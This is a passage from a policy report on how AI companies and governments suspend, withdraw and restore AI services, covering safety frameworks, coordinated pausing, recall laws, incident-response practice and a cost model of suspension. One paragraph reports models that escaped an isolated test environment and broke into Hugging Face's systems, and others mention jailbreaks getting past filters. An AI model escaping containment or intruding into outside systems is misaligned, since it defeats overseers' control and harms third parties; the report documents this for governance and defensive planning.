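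Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. The other is when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research. Neither promise would apply in a close race between companies with safeguards of mixed quality, which is roughly what FAR.AI's tests found in July.

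OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting was far below that level. OpenAI promises not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If it later finds reasonable evidence that the safeguards are failing, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient, but it does not promise to withdraw the model if they aren't.

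At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and tries to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides. The board can reverse the decision, and there is a fast track for urgent cases. OpenAI could therefore withdraw a model very quickly, but the person deciding is also responsible for the revenue the company would lose.

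OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, though they could still be weak if the other company has hardly any.

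In summer 2026 OpenAI showed that it will stop some work even when doing so considerably disrupts its plans. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models escaped their isolated environment during internal tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

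OpenAI also introduced a strict rule for internal work. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A similar rule for ChatGPT would be much more disruptive, because pausing a training run delays researchers, while pausing ChatGPT could affect a billion people. But OpenAI could apply the rule to a single new feature. If xAI had applied such a rule to Grok's image editing, the feature would have gone offline on 2 January.

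Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, staff must prepare a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before the model's general release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

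This rule is clear for an unreleased model but less helpful if new evidence undermines the safety case after release, because Google must then decide whether people can keep using the model while staff repair it. An analysis of the latest version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

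### Do the promises bind?

All three companies can rewrite their own policies, as Anthropic did in February, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, gives some promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law lets companies choose most of what they promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, does not commit the company to withdrawing a released model in any particular circumstances. Anthropic covers California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. A company that included a firm promise to withdraw models in its legal framework would take on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer promises avoid.

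When OpenAI approves a model under its legal framework, it records why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI would have a better rule for when to restrict or suspend a service if it published those conditions and committed to act on them.

### The cost of stopping alone

Suppose companies A and B offer models that give criminals the same help, and suspending service costs either company $10 million in sales. If only one suspends, it loses another $20 million in business to its competitor. Each company values the harm prevented at $15 million if both stop, but at only $3 million if one stops, because most of the criminals switch to the other model. The table shows the result for A.

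| | B keeps running | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps running | No change | Gains $23 million |
| A stops | Loses $27 million | Gains $5 million |

The two companies would be better off if both stopped their models than if both kept them running. But each does better by keeping its own model running, whatever the other does, so if they decide separately, neither stops.

The result changes if criminals cannot get the same help elsewhere and customers come back afterwards. Stopping would then prevent $15 million of harm and cost A $10 million, so it would be worthwhile even if no other provider stopped. xAI was probably close to this position with Grok's image editing in January 2026.

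Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge is also mainly about development, where a company that stops for six months may never catch up. Suspending one released model for a week sets a company back much less, especially if customers can use the previous model, as Fable 5's users could. Competition makes it hard to suspend a model with close competitors for long, but it is a weak reason to leave a dangerous feature on for a few more days.

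### Could companies agree to stop together?

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a way around this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers are told about the result, and they pause related work.
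4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways pausing could work. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement that sets out when they will pause. They could also hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. Finally, the law could require them to run the tests and pause if a model fails.

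The proposal is mainly about developing models, but companies could use the same steps for released ones. Had they done so when Amazon told Anthropic about the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic would have told the other developers, who would have tested their own models and found that several could do the same things. The developers could then have agreed either that all of them should block the technique or that it was too minor to matter, and no company would have suffered alone.

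Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) is a serious obstacle to companies suspending their services jointly. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or go without. The companies could argue that the safety benefit outweighs the harm to customers, but they might have to prove it in court years later, and American plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

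Alaga and Schuett consider this one of the main problems to solve. The risk is lower if each company decides for itself, but then a company can choose to keep going. With a shared auditor, the companies would not need to tell each other their plans, although they would still have agreed in advance to stop. A legal duty to stop avoids most of the problem, because a company that stops when the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone. OpenAI now favours slowing development when safety requires it, through a combination of collective action by the leading companies and government intervention.

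Enforcement is also difficult. A company could claim to have paused training and continue in secret. Secretly continuing a public service would be harder, since anyone can check whether it still works, though the company could quietly keep serving large customers. Companies may also disagree about which test results are bad enough to require stopping, and a company that must stop whenever it finds a danger has a reason not to look hard for one.

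Some developers will not join. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, belongs to a Chinese company that would have little reason to follow an American agreement. If Kimi stayed available, the companies that suspended their models would again lose customers, and attackers would switch to Kimi.

### Which laws allow an authority to order withdrawal?

A law is most useful in an emergency if it lets an authority order a withdrawal quickly, based on evidence the company can see and challenge. This is how the main laws compared in early December 2026.

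| Law | Can an authority order withdrawal? | Evidence needed | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, in effect | The measure must be necessary and appropriate | No fixed deadline | EU courts |
| EU AI Act, risky AI systems | Yes | An evaluation showing that the system breaks the Act, or is dangerous despite complying | Usually within 15 working days of the order, if the system breaks the Act | National courts |
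| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes | A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one | No fixed deadline | Administrative review or a lawsuit |
| California's SB 53 | No, only fines | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, only fines | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, separately from products built on them. The European Commission supervises the models and can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall one. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used them to withdraw a model yet.

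The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU, only if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Oddly, the Act does not apply this test to withdrawing a model, which is more drastic. The Commission would still have to show a court that the withdrawal was proportionate.

The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in an emergency the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. If the company challenges the measure in court, it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends it. These protections are reasonable, and much better than the 90 minutes Anthropic got from the US government in June.

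National authorities supervise most AI products and can act over risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Their power is therefore better suited to dealing with misuse such as fake nude images, which may hurt thousands of people without threatening the whole EU. If an authority evaluates a system and finds a violation, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, up to 15 working days away. A recall can include disabling the service for people who already use it.

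Fifteen working days is a long time for misuse that spreads quickly. At the 6,700 sexualised images an hour counted in early January, Grok would have made about 3.4 million in three weeks. An authority can set a shorter deadline, but only after finishing its evaluation. Other laws may be faster, as they were when Italy suspended ChatGPT under privacy law and an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop making sexualised images without consent.

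The EU has started enforcing parts of the Act, but its more consequential rules on high-risk systems are still to come, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

China's interim rules on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, deal with misuse more directly than any of the Western laws covered here. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must take steps such as warning the user, restricting their functions or suspending their access. It must also keep records and report to the authorities.

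In China, officials can order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. A company can ask for an administrative review or sue, but the order normally stays in force during the review or lawsuit.

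These rules would have required a company in xAI's position to stop generating the illegal images as soon as it knew about them. They would also have required OpenAI to report a user like Van Rootselaar if it judged that she was using ChatGPT for something illegal, whether or not an attack seemed imminent. But in China, illegal content includes text that the authorities consider subversive or damaging to the country's image. Companies must therefore also censor political criticism and report the people who write it.

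California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

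Neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to suspend the model. The New York legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed it from the final version. The laws also focus on catastrophes. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a developer would probably not have had to report the 2025 espionage campaign.

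The reports are still useful because officials can learn from them about a danger that only the company has seen, and can then use another law or ask the company to act. But a state that learns about an emergency quickly may still lose time looking for a law that lets it respond.

California nearly adopted a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully, including all copies under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models while smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

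The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a company that failed to take reasonable care and ask a court to stop people using the model, as The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* explains. Officials could not have shut down a model themselves. AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that a maker of electric motors cannot guarantee that nobody will use one in a bomb. This is a fair argument against blaming a developer for every crime its users commit, but a weak one against the shutdown requirement, because a company can switch off a model it hosts, while a motor manufacturer cannot switch off a motor it has sold.

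**Federal bills.** The United States has no federal law designed for withdrawing AI models, which is partly why the government used export controls against Fable 5. Two proposals would change this, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Neither had become law by 4 December.

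Approval before release is less disruptive than withdrawal because nobody depends on the model yet. But it would not have helped much with Grok unless xAI also needed approval for major new features, because Grok had been available for years before xAI added the image feature. Evaluators inside the company could notice such a change and see evidence of misuse as it arrived. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and AI models may be very different by then.

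### Should governments be able to recall models?

The best reason to give governments a recall power is that companies have too much to lose from stopping. xAI left its image feature running while the harm was visible to everyone. A government can also make all competitors stop at once. In the example with companies A and B, a rule covering both would leave each $5 million better off. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its safety recommendations is probably to have third parties judge the safety of all leading developers' systems.

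A law would also be fairer to companies than the improvised order against Fable 5 in June. Officials are likely to intervene in an emergency even without a suitable law, and they will then use whatever power is available.

Some people would prefer to let victims sue. Companies would then have a financial reason to withdraw dangerous services early, and no official would be able to switch off a chatbot. In a poll by The Argument, 79% of respondents said companies should definitely or probably be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. But law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI companies liable without proof of negligence, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Lawsuits also take years, so a woman can win compensation for fake nude images of her, but usually too late to stop people from making them.

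The most serious objection to a recall power is that governments could misuse it for political ends. A government could suspend a chatbot because it criticised the president, or because its maker refused a military contract. Even a private threat of suspension might lead the company to change its chatbot's answers, and no court would hear about it. The law should therefore allow recalls only for specified serious harms, exclude lawful political speech as a reason, and require officials to publish their orders and any informal requests, with secret evidence removed.

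Officials can also make honest mistakes, such as acting on one alarming demonstration without knowing that five other models can do the same thing. They also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack they failed to prevent but may hardly notice the work that millions of people lose when a service is suspended. Companies have the opposite bias, so it would be unwise to let either decide alone for long.

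A reasonable compromise is to let a regulator suspend a service immediately for up to seven days, then require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The regulator would have to explain the danger in writing, show why a narrower restriction would not work and list what the company must fix. If this rule had applied to Fable 5, the government would have had to present its evidence by 19 June or let the model return 12 days earlier than it did.

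Seven days is not much time to prepare a technical case, but courts can rule quickly on temporary orders. In the California stalking case, the judge ruled four days after Doe sued. A judge could hear confidential evidence in private and appoint an independent expert to test the model. If the evidence were still unclear, the judge could extend the suspension by a week or replace it with a limit on the dangerous feature.

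## What a company needs in place to suspend and restore a service

A company that decides or is ordered to suspend an AI service has to act quickly without endangering people who depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages.

| Stage | People | Tools and records | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Someone with authority to suspend the service, and a deputy on every shift | Written triggers, contracts, a list of essential customers | Staff argue about who may act while the misuse continues |
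| Monitoring | Analysts on duty day and night | Alerts, and logs of prompts, answers and model versions | The company learns of the misuse from the news, or cannot tell which accounts to ban |
| Execution | An incident lead, engineers, and staff to call customers and the authorities | Separate controls for accounts, features and partners' copies | The company switches off too much, or leaves a copy running |
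| Recovery | Outside testers, and someone independent to approve the return | Test results from before and after the repair | The misuse starts again, or the service stays off for no good reason |

The scheme comes from a 2012 guide to computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide. In 2012 an organisation could usually finish its response within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guide therefore recommends that staff share lessons during an incident instead of waiting for a final review. For example, an AI company that learns how a jailbreak works could warn its competitors the same day.

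The new guide covers computer security in general. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing response plans do not fit the risks specific to advanced AI. It calls for playbooks tested in practice, each giving step-by-step instructions for one kind of incident.

### Triggers and the person who can act on them

A trigger is a written rule about what evidence should lead to what action. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, if someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by similar means, the company calls an emergency meeting. It then moves everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous model. With a rule like this, staff don't have to decide under pressure how much evidence is enough, which OpenAI's employees had to do when they debated whether to report Van Rootselaar.

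A trigger also has to depend on something the company can see. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model begins giving irrelevant answers at 1 a.m. Access is set to shut off automatically for most customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the bad answers, because other software receives the rest. Even if users marked every bad answer they saw, the service would reach the limit only when 30% of all answers were bad, which takes about two hours in the scenario.

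The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the overnight team consults the plan and shuts the model down completely without asking them. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, divides the work similarly in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer carries it out. Lawyers advise but have no veto.

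Toyota let any worker on its production line stop the line by pulling a cord. Letting any employee suspend a chatbot with a billion users would be reckless, but an analyst could reasonably be allowed to switch off one new feature for an hour. The overnight lead could be allowed to suspend a model for up to 12 hours, after which a senior executive would have to decide whether to extend the suspension. Nelson and colleagues suggest time limits of this kind for emergency measures. A limit reduces the harm from a mistaken suspension, so the lead has less reason to hesitate. However, the service should not come back automatically if the executive doesn't respond in time.

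Some measures, such as filters that block instructions for making a pathogen, have to be automatic because no human reviewer could act before the user reads the output. Automatically suspending a whole service is riskier, because someone who wanted the service offline could trigger the suspension.

Companies should also practise. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, while Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends at least one AI-specific exercise a year. NVIDIA's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes regular safety drills. A useful drill would include phoning the executives at 3 a.m. and switching off a test copy of the service.

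### Contracts and partners' copies

Contracts with business customers often guarantee that a service will be available for a minimum amount of time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies, because otherwise the guarantee puts pressure on the company to restore a dangerous model. Customers should insist that the exception be narrow, or the company could use it to excuse ordinary breakdowns. The company can also agree in advance to give refunds or credits. They also suggest that AI companies could share the cost of a withdrawal through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do for large losses.

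Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model disappeared from Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms and from GitHub Copilot at once, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). Tasks in progress began to fail, and new requests went to another model.

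*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of the cloud companies regained access to Fable 5 slightly later than users of Anthropic's own platforms. A hospital that buys access through a cloud company may therefore need its fallback for longer.

The company needs an up-to-date list of where the model runs to withdraw every copy, and a contact at each partner company who can be reached at night. The contracts should specify whether a partner must wait for instructions or may switch the model off itself. Otherwise, each side may assume that the other is acting.

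### Seeing enough to switch off less

Analysts can learn of misuse from automated alerts, customers, outside researchers and journalists. If too many alerts are false, analysts start to assume the next one is too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

Japan's AI Safety Institute judges readiness by whether staff can see what an AI system is doing and whether they can control it. According to its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), good control with poor visibility leads to excessive measures, such as suspending a whole system because nobody can tell which part is causing the trouble. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it cut off everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.

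Investigators need records made before anyone knew of the incident. As Microsoft points out, a model that gives a harmful answer today may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, so investigators can't count on reproducing what happened. CoSAI recommends keeping the user's prompt, the company's own instructions to the model, the exact answer, the model version and a list of any tools the model used. In the programme of an event held by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity similarly warns that investigations of AI agents fail if the company did not capture such details beforehand.

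These records contain people's private conversations. Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this had a downside with customers. Even 30 days may be too short to catch an attacker who spreads the work over several months. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary chats on schedule but copy a suspicious account's records to secure storage as soon as someone flags it.

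### Acting before the cause is clear

Microsoft divides the response into three periods. In the first hour, staff block known harmful prompts, add filters or restrict access. Over the first 24 hours, they extend these measures to variations of the attack, and in the following days or weeks they fix the underlying problem. At least one measure has to be ready to use within 60 minutes, even if no one knows the cause. Speed matters because an AI service can do harm quickly, as Grok did in January.

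CoSAI advises staff to copy the evidence before they contain an incident, which could use up much of that hour. A company that already keeps good logs can mostly avoid this delay. If it doesn't have them and people are in danger, it should stop the harm first, even if that means losing some evidence.

Investigators sometimes let an attacker continue so they can learn more. Nelson and colleagues describe redirecting the attacker to an isolated system, but they advise consulting lawyers first and warn that the delay can be dangerous. An AI company that watches while its model keeps answering is still helping the attacker, so it should let the attacker continue only if it can make the answers useless to them.

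Staff should also record what they saw separately from what they think it means, as the forum post *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends. In the Fable 5 dispute, both sides could have agreed on what the model had done, even though they disagreed about how serious it was.

### Users who cannot safely lose the service

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to summarise patients' records, and an ambulance service uses it to translate emergency calls. If the company withdraws the model at 2 a.m., both need a replacement immediately. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, described the Fable 5 suspension as a warning to businesses that use such models. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, calls for plans that let an organisation keep working by hand or offer a reduced service.

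Any fallback can fail. An older model may have the same weakness as the new one, so the company has to test it before moving all users to it. Another supplier may not have enough capacity if thousands of customers switch to it in the same hour. Staff can take over only if enough of them are on shift and they still know how to do the work, so an ambulance service, for example, should regularly practise working without the model. O'Brien and colleagues think it may be safer to limit the use of AI in some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, than to rely on a fallback.

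The company can also keep essential customers connected while it cuts off everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues give emergency services and energy companies as examples. Cutting off these customers could lead to deaths, and they are unlikely to be the source of the misuse because the company can check in advance who they are and how they use the model.

However, attackers can hijack approved accounts. In one of the paper's scenarios, the company cuts off everyone because the attackers have a leaked model that is good at hacking and could use it to break into approved customers' accounts. This worry is realistic, since criminals misused Claude with a customer's stolen key in 2026.

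The risk of a hijacked account increases with the number of approved customers. If each customer has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its account during the suspension, the chance of at least one hijacking is about 18% with 20 customers and more than 99% with 500. The company should therefore approve only customers who would be in danger without the service, however much others pay. It can also make a stolen account less useful by accepting requests only from the customer's own network and allowing only the customer's usual tasks. For example, a hospital that uses the model to summarise records could be blocked from using it to write software.

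### Tests for restoring access

The company should need more evidence to restore a service than to suspend it, because once the service is suspended it has time to collect that evidence. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which a company or an independent safety board could pause a trial if a volunteer fell ill. The board then investigated and made a recommendation for regulators to review. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Getting approval from that many regulators would be too slow for most AI services, but it is sensible to let a company suspend a service on its own and have someone independent check its work before it restores the service.

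Before restoring access, the company should find the cause and show that removing it stops the misuse. Microsoft warns that investigators may never find a single cause, because a harmful answer can result from a combination of training data, later adjustments and the user's prompt. In that case, the company may be able to restore the service without the affected feature. If it cannot do that safely and the possible harm is catastrophic, it may have to retire the model.

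Outsiders should then test the repair, because the company's engineers may test only the attack they have just fixed. The testers should repeat the original attack and try many variations. One failed attempt proves little, since the model's answers vary. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about

3 / *n*

If 300 attempted attacks all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%, and if 3,000 all fail, it is probably below 0.1%. This applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and a new kind could work much more often.

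The company should also check that harmless use still works after the repair. To do this, it should keep a set of ordinary requests and compare how many the service completes before and after. Anthropic did not publish such a comparison for Fable 5's new classifier, and some users complained within days of the model's return that its performance had got worse. Published results would have helped show whether they were right.

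A restored service can also work for most people but remain unusable for a few. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable 5 was not yet suitable for professional biology research because it still passed many such requests to another model. Testing only coding requests would not have revealed this problem.

Finally, the company has to keep monitoring the service after it returns. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair, with written conditions for ending it. CoSAI recommends restoring access gradually, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Gradual restoration limits the damage if the repair fails. Attackers may not be among the first users to regain access, so the watch period should continue well after everyone is back.

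### An invented incident, hour by hour

In this example, a company offers a new AI model through chat and through agents that can run software. It has 20 approved essential customers, and its plan lets the overnight lead suspend the model for up to 12 hours.

| Time | What staff know | What they do | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 11 p.m. | A hospital reports ransomware, which locks its files until it pays. The attackers' code points to one customer account | Save the account's records and block it | If the account's owner is also a victim, give them a new key instead of a ban |
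| Midnight | Fourteen more accounts are using the same jailbreak against three hospitals | Block them, warn the hospitals and police, and switch off agents for new customers | If no more accounts appear by morning, give new customers their agents back |
| Saturday, 1 a.m. | The attackers return through older, stolen accounts. A rough filter stops half of their requests | Switch off agents for everyone except approved customers, but leave chat running | If the attacks continue through chat, suspend the model |
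| 2 a.m. | The attackers are getting code from chat and running it themselves. One hospital is turning ambulances away | Suspend the model for all but the 20 approved customers. Offer everyone else an older model that failed at the attackers' task in a quick test | If the attackers can do equally well with another company's model, consider an earlier return |
| 4 a.m. | The jailbreak arrives from an approved clinic's account | Cut off the clinic and phone it to start its manual procedure. Limit the other 19 customers to their usual tasks | If attackers hijack a second approved account, cut off all 20 |
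| 9 a.m. | The filter does not read text inside compressed files, and the jailbreak depends on this | The chief executive extends the suspension to 3 p.m. while outsiders test the model with file uploads switched off | If a tester gets through, keep the model off and look for another cause |
| 3 p.m. | All 3,000 test attempts have failed, and ordinary chat works normally | Restore chat without uploads, first to approved customers and then to everyone | If the attacks resume, suspend the model again |
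| Tuesday, noon | A repaired filter passes outside tests. It wrongly blocks 2% of harmless files, up from 1% | Restore uploads and agents to 5% of users, then to everyone, and watch closely for two weeks | If false positives rise much further, switch uploads off again and adjust the filter |

The overnight lead has good reason to suspend the model at 2 a.m. Patients are in danger, and the attackers have got past each of the narrower limits. The lead does not know the cause, and the attackers may have another tool. But a mistaken suspension would leave most users with an older model for one night, whereas waiting could put more hospitals at risk.

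At 9 a.m. the company could restore chat with uploads switched off. It waits another six hours because the engineers may have found only one of several ways past the filter. The delay is inconvenient for users, but most of them have the older model, and the essential customers have access or a fallback. If the older model had not been available, the case for restoring chat sooner would have been stronger.

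Switching off file uploads at midnight would have stopped the attack without a suspension. The staff could not have known this, because the logs recorded the names of compressed files but not their contents. The company should start saving the contents of files from flagged accounts and give the overnight lead a way to switch off uploads. It should also require approved customers to connect from their own networks, which would have made the clinic's stolen key much harder to use.

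## When full suspension beats a narrower restriction

In the invented incident, the overnight lead suspended the model only after the attackers had got past every narrower limit. The choice is usually less obvious. A suspension stops more of the misuse than a restriction does, but it also disrupts other users much more, since a restriction affects them little. A simple calculation can help a provider compare the two.

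### The comparison

All the numbers here are illustrative, and harms and benefits share the same made-up unit.

- *M* is the harm that misuse of the service does per day.
- *d* is the share of that harm that would still happen after a suspension, because the misusers would move to other tools.
- *B* is the daily benefit that legitimate users get from the service and could not get from a fallback.
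- *e* is the share of the preventable harm that a narrower restriction stops.
- *b* is the share of the benefit that the restriction costs.

A suspension prevents (1 − *d*)*M* of harm per day and costs *B*. The restriction prevents *e*(1 − *d*)*M* and costs *bB*. Suspension is therefore better than the restriction when

(1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)*M* > (1 − *b*)*B*

The left side is the extra harm that suspension prevents, and the right side is the extra benefit that users lose.

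Suppose *M* is 100, *d* is 0.5, *B* is 20 and *b* is 0.05. Suspension prevents 50 units of harm and loses 20 units of benefit, a net gain of 30 a day. A restriction that stops 90% of the preventable harm prevents 45 and loses 1, so its net gain is 44 and it is better than suspension. If the restriction stops only 30%, its net gain is 14, and suspension is better. The two are equal when the restriction stops 62%.

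A provider can estimate *e* by testing the restriction, as outsiders did when they got past Grok's partial limits. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* argues that a good filter would have been easy to build because people who misused Grok's image tools kept using the same words. Blocking those words would have had little effect on other users, so *e* would have been high and *b* low. The report adds that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana was far less visible, which suggests that even basic safeguards help. But Grok posted its pictures in public, so part of the difference may be that abuse of the other tools was harder to see.

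*B* depends heavily on what legitimate users can use instead. If they could get half of the 20 units from an older model, *B* would fall to 10, and a restriction would have to stop 81% of the preventable harm to match suspension. *B* should also include the work of people who use the model to defend computer systems. The losses measured in Italy in 2023 are too old to give a reliable figure for a suspension now.

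The preventable harm, (1 − *d*)*M*, is similar to what Anthropic calls "uplift", meaning how much more harm people cause with AI than without it. But a provider deciding whether to suspend one service has to compare the harm people would cause with and without that service. This difference is smaller than the uplift if criminals can get similar help from a competitor.

### How much misuse moves elsewhere

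Displacement has a large effect on the result. The table shows the net gain per day in the same example, compared with doing nothing.

| Share of harm displaced | Full suspension | Restriction that stops 90% | Restriction that stops 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 89 | 29 |
| 50% | 30 | 44 | 14 |
| 75% | 5 | 21.5 | 6.5 |
| 90% | −10 | 8 | 2 |

When 90% of the harm moves elsewhere, suspension does more harm than good. The weak restriction still helps slightly, because it disrupts legitimate users so little.

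Nobody appears to have measured whether suspending an AI service displaces misuse to other services, but criminologists have studied displacement for other crimes. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder, such as better locks or lighting. Displacement was the exception, and when it happened, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. This is good evidence against assuming that misuse always moves. However, AI misuse may move more easily than burglary, since switching chatbots may only require opening another tab, while a burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to learn new streets.

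Evidence from online crime is less encouraging. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied police action against "booters", websites that customers pay to knock other people's sites or connections offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but the effect lasted at most about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had hardly any effect.

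More than half of the booters in the first round came back under new addresses, typically within a day. A provider that suspends its own service won't reopen it under a new address, so the booter results may understate what a suspension can achieve. But the returning sites had lost 80–90% of their visitors, and the number of attacks still recovered, so many customers had probably gone to other booters.

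These results suggest that *d* increases with time as people find substitutes. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and rises steadily to 0.9 over six weeks. With the other numbers unchanged, suspension is better than doing nothing only until *d* passes 0.8, after about a month. Legitimate users will also find substitutes, which lowers *B* and makes a longer suspension easier to justify. A provider should therefore update both estimates during a suspension.

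*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing fake pornography of real people. The site closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images. The study compared the deepfake sections of three other websites with a weighted mix of other pornography sections on the same sites. After the closure, one site's deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than expected, and a request board on the forum 4chan received about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images.

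The study shows that demand continued after the closure, but not how much of it came from former MrDeepfakes users. That site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its former users probably account for only part of the increase elsewhere. On the first site, the increase also began in March, before the closure. Still, many members of Reddit's deepfake forum moved to MrDeepfakes after Reddit banned the forum, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

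Some people who misuse AI already have accounts with several providers. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes users of Chinese-language accounts who researched automated phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords) with ChatGPT and wanted to run it on DeepSeek. Another group appeared to use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. For people like these, *d* may be close to 1 from the first day. It was probably much lower for most people who misused Grok.

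*d* can be greater than 1 if attackers move to a model on their own computers, where no provider can see them and warn their victims. Suspension then makes things worse even if it doesn't harm legitimate users.

### Suspending before the facts are known

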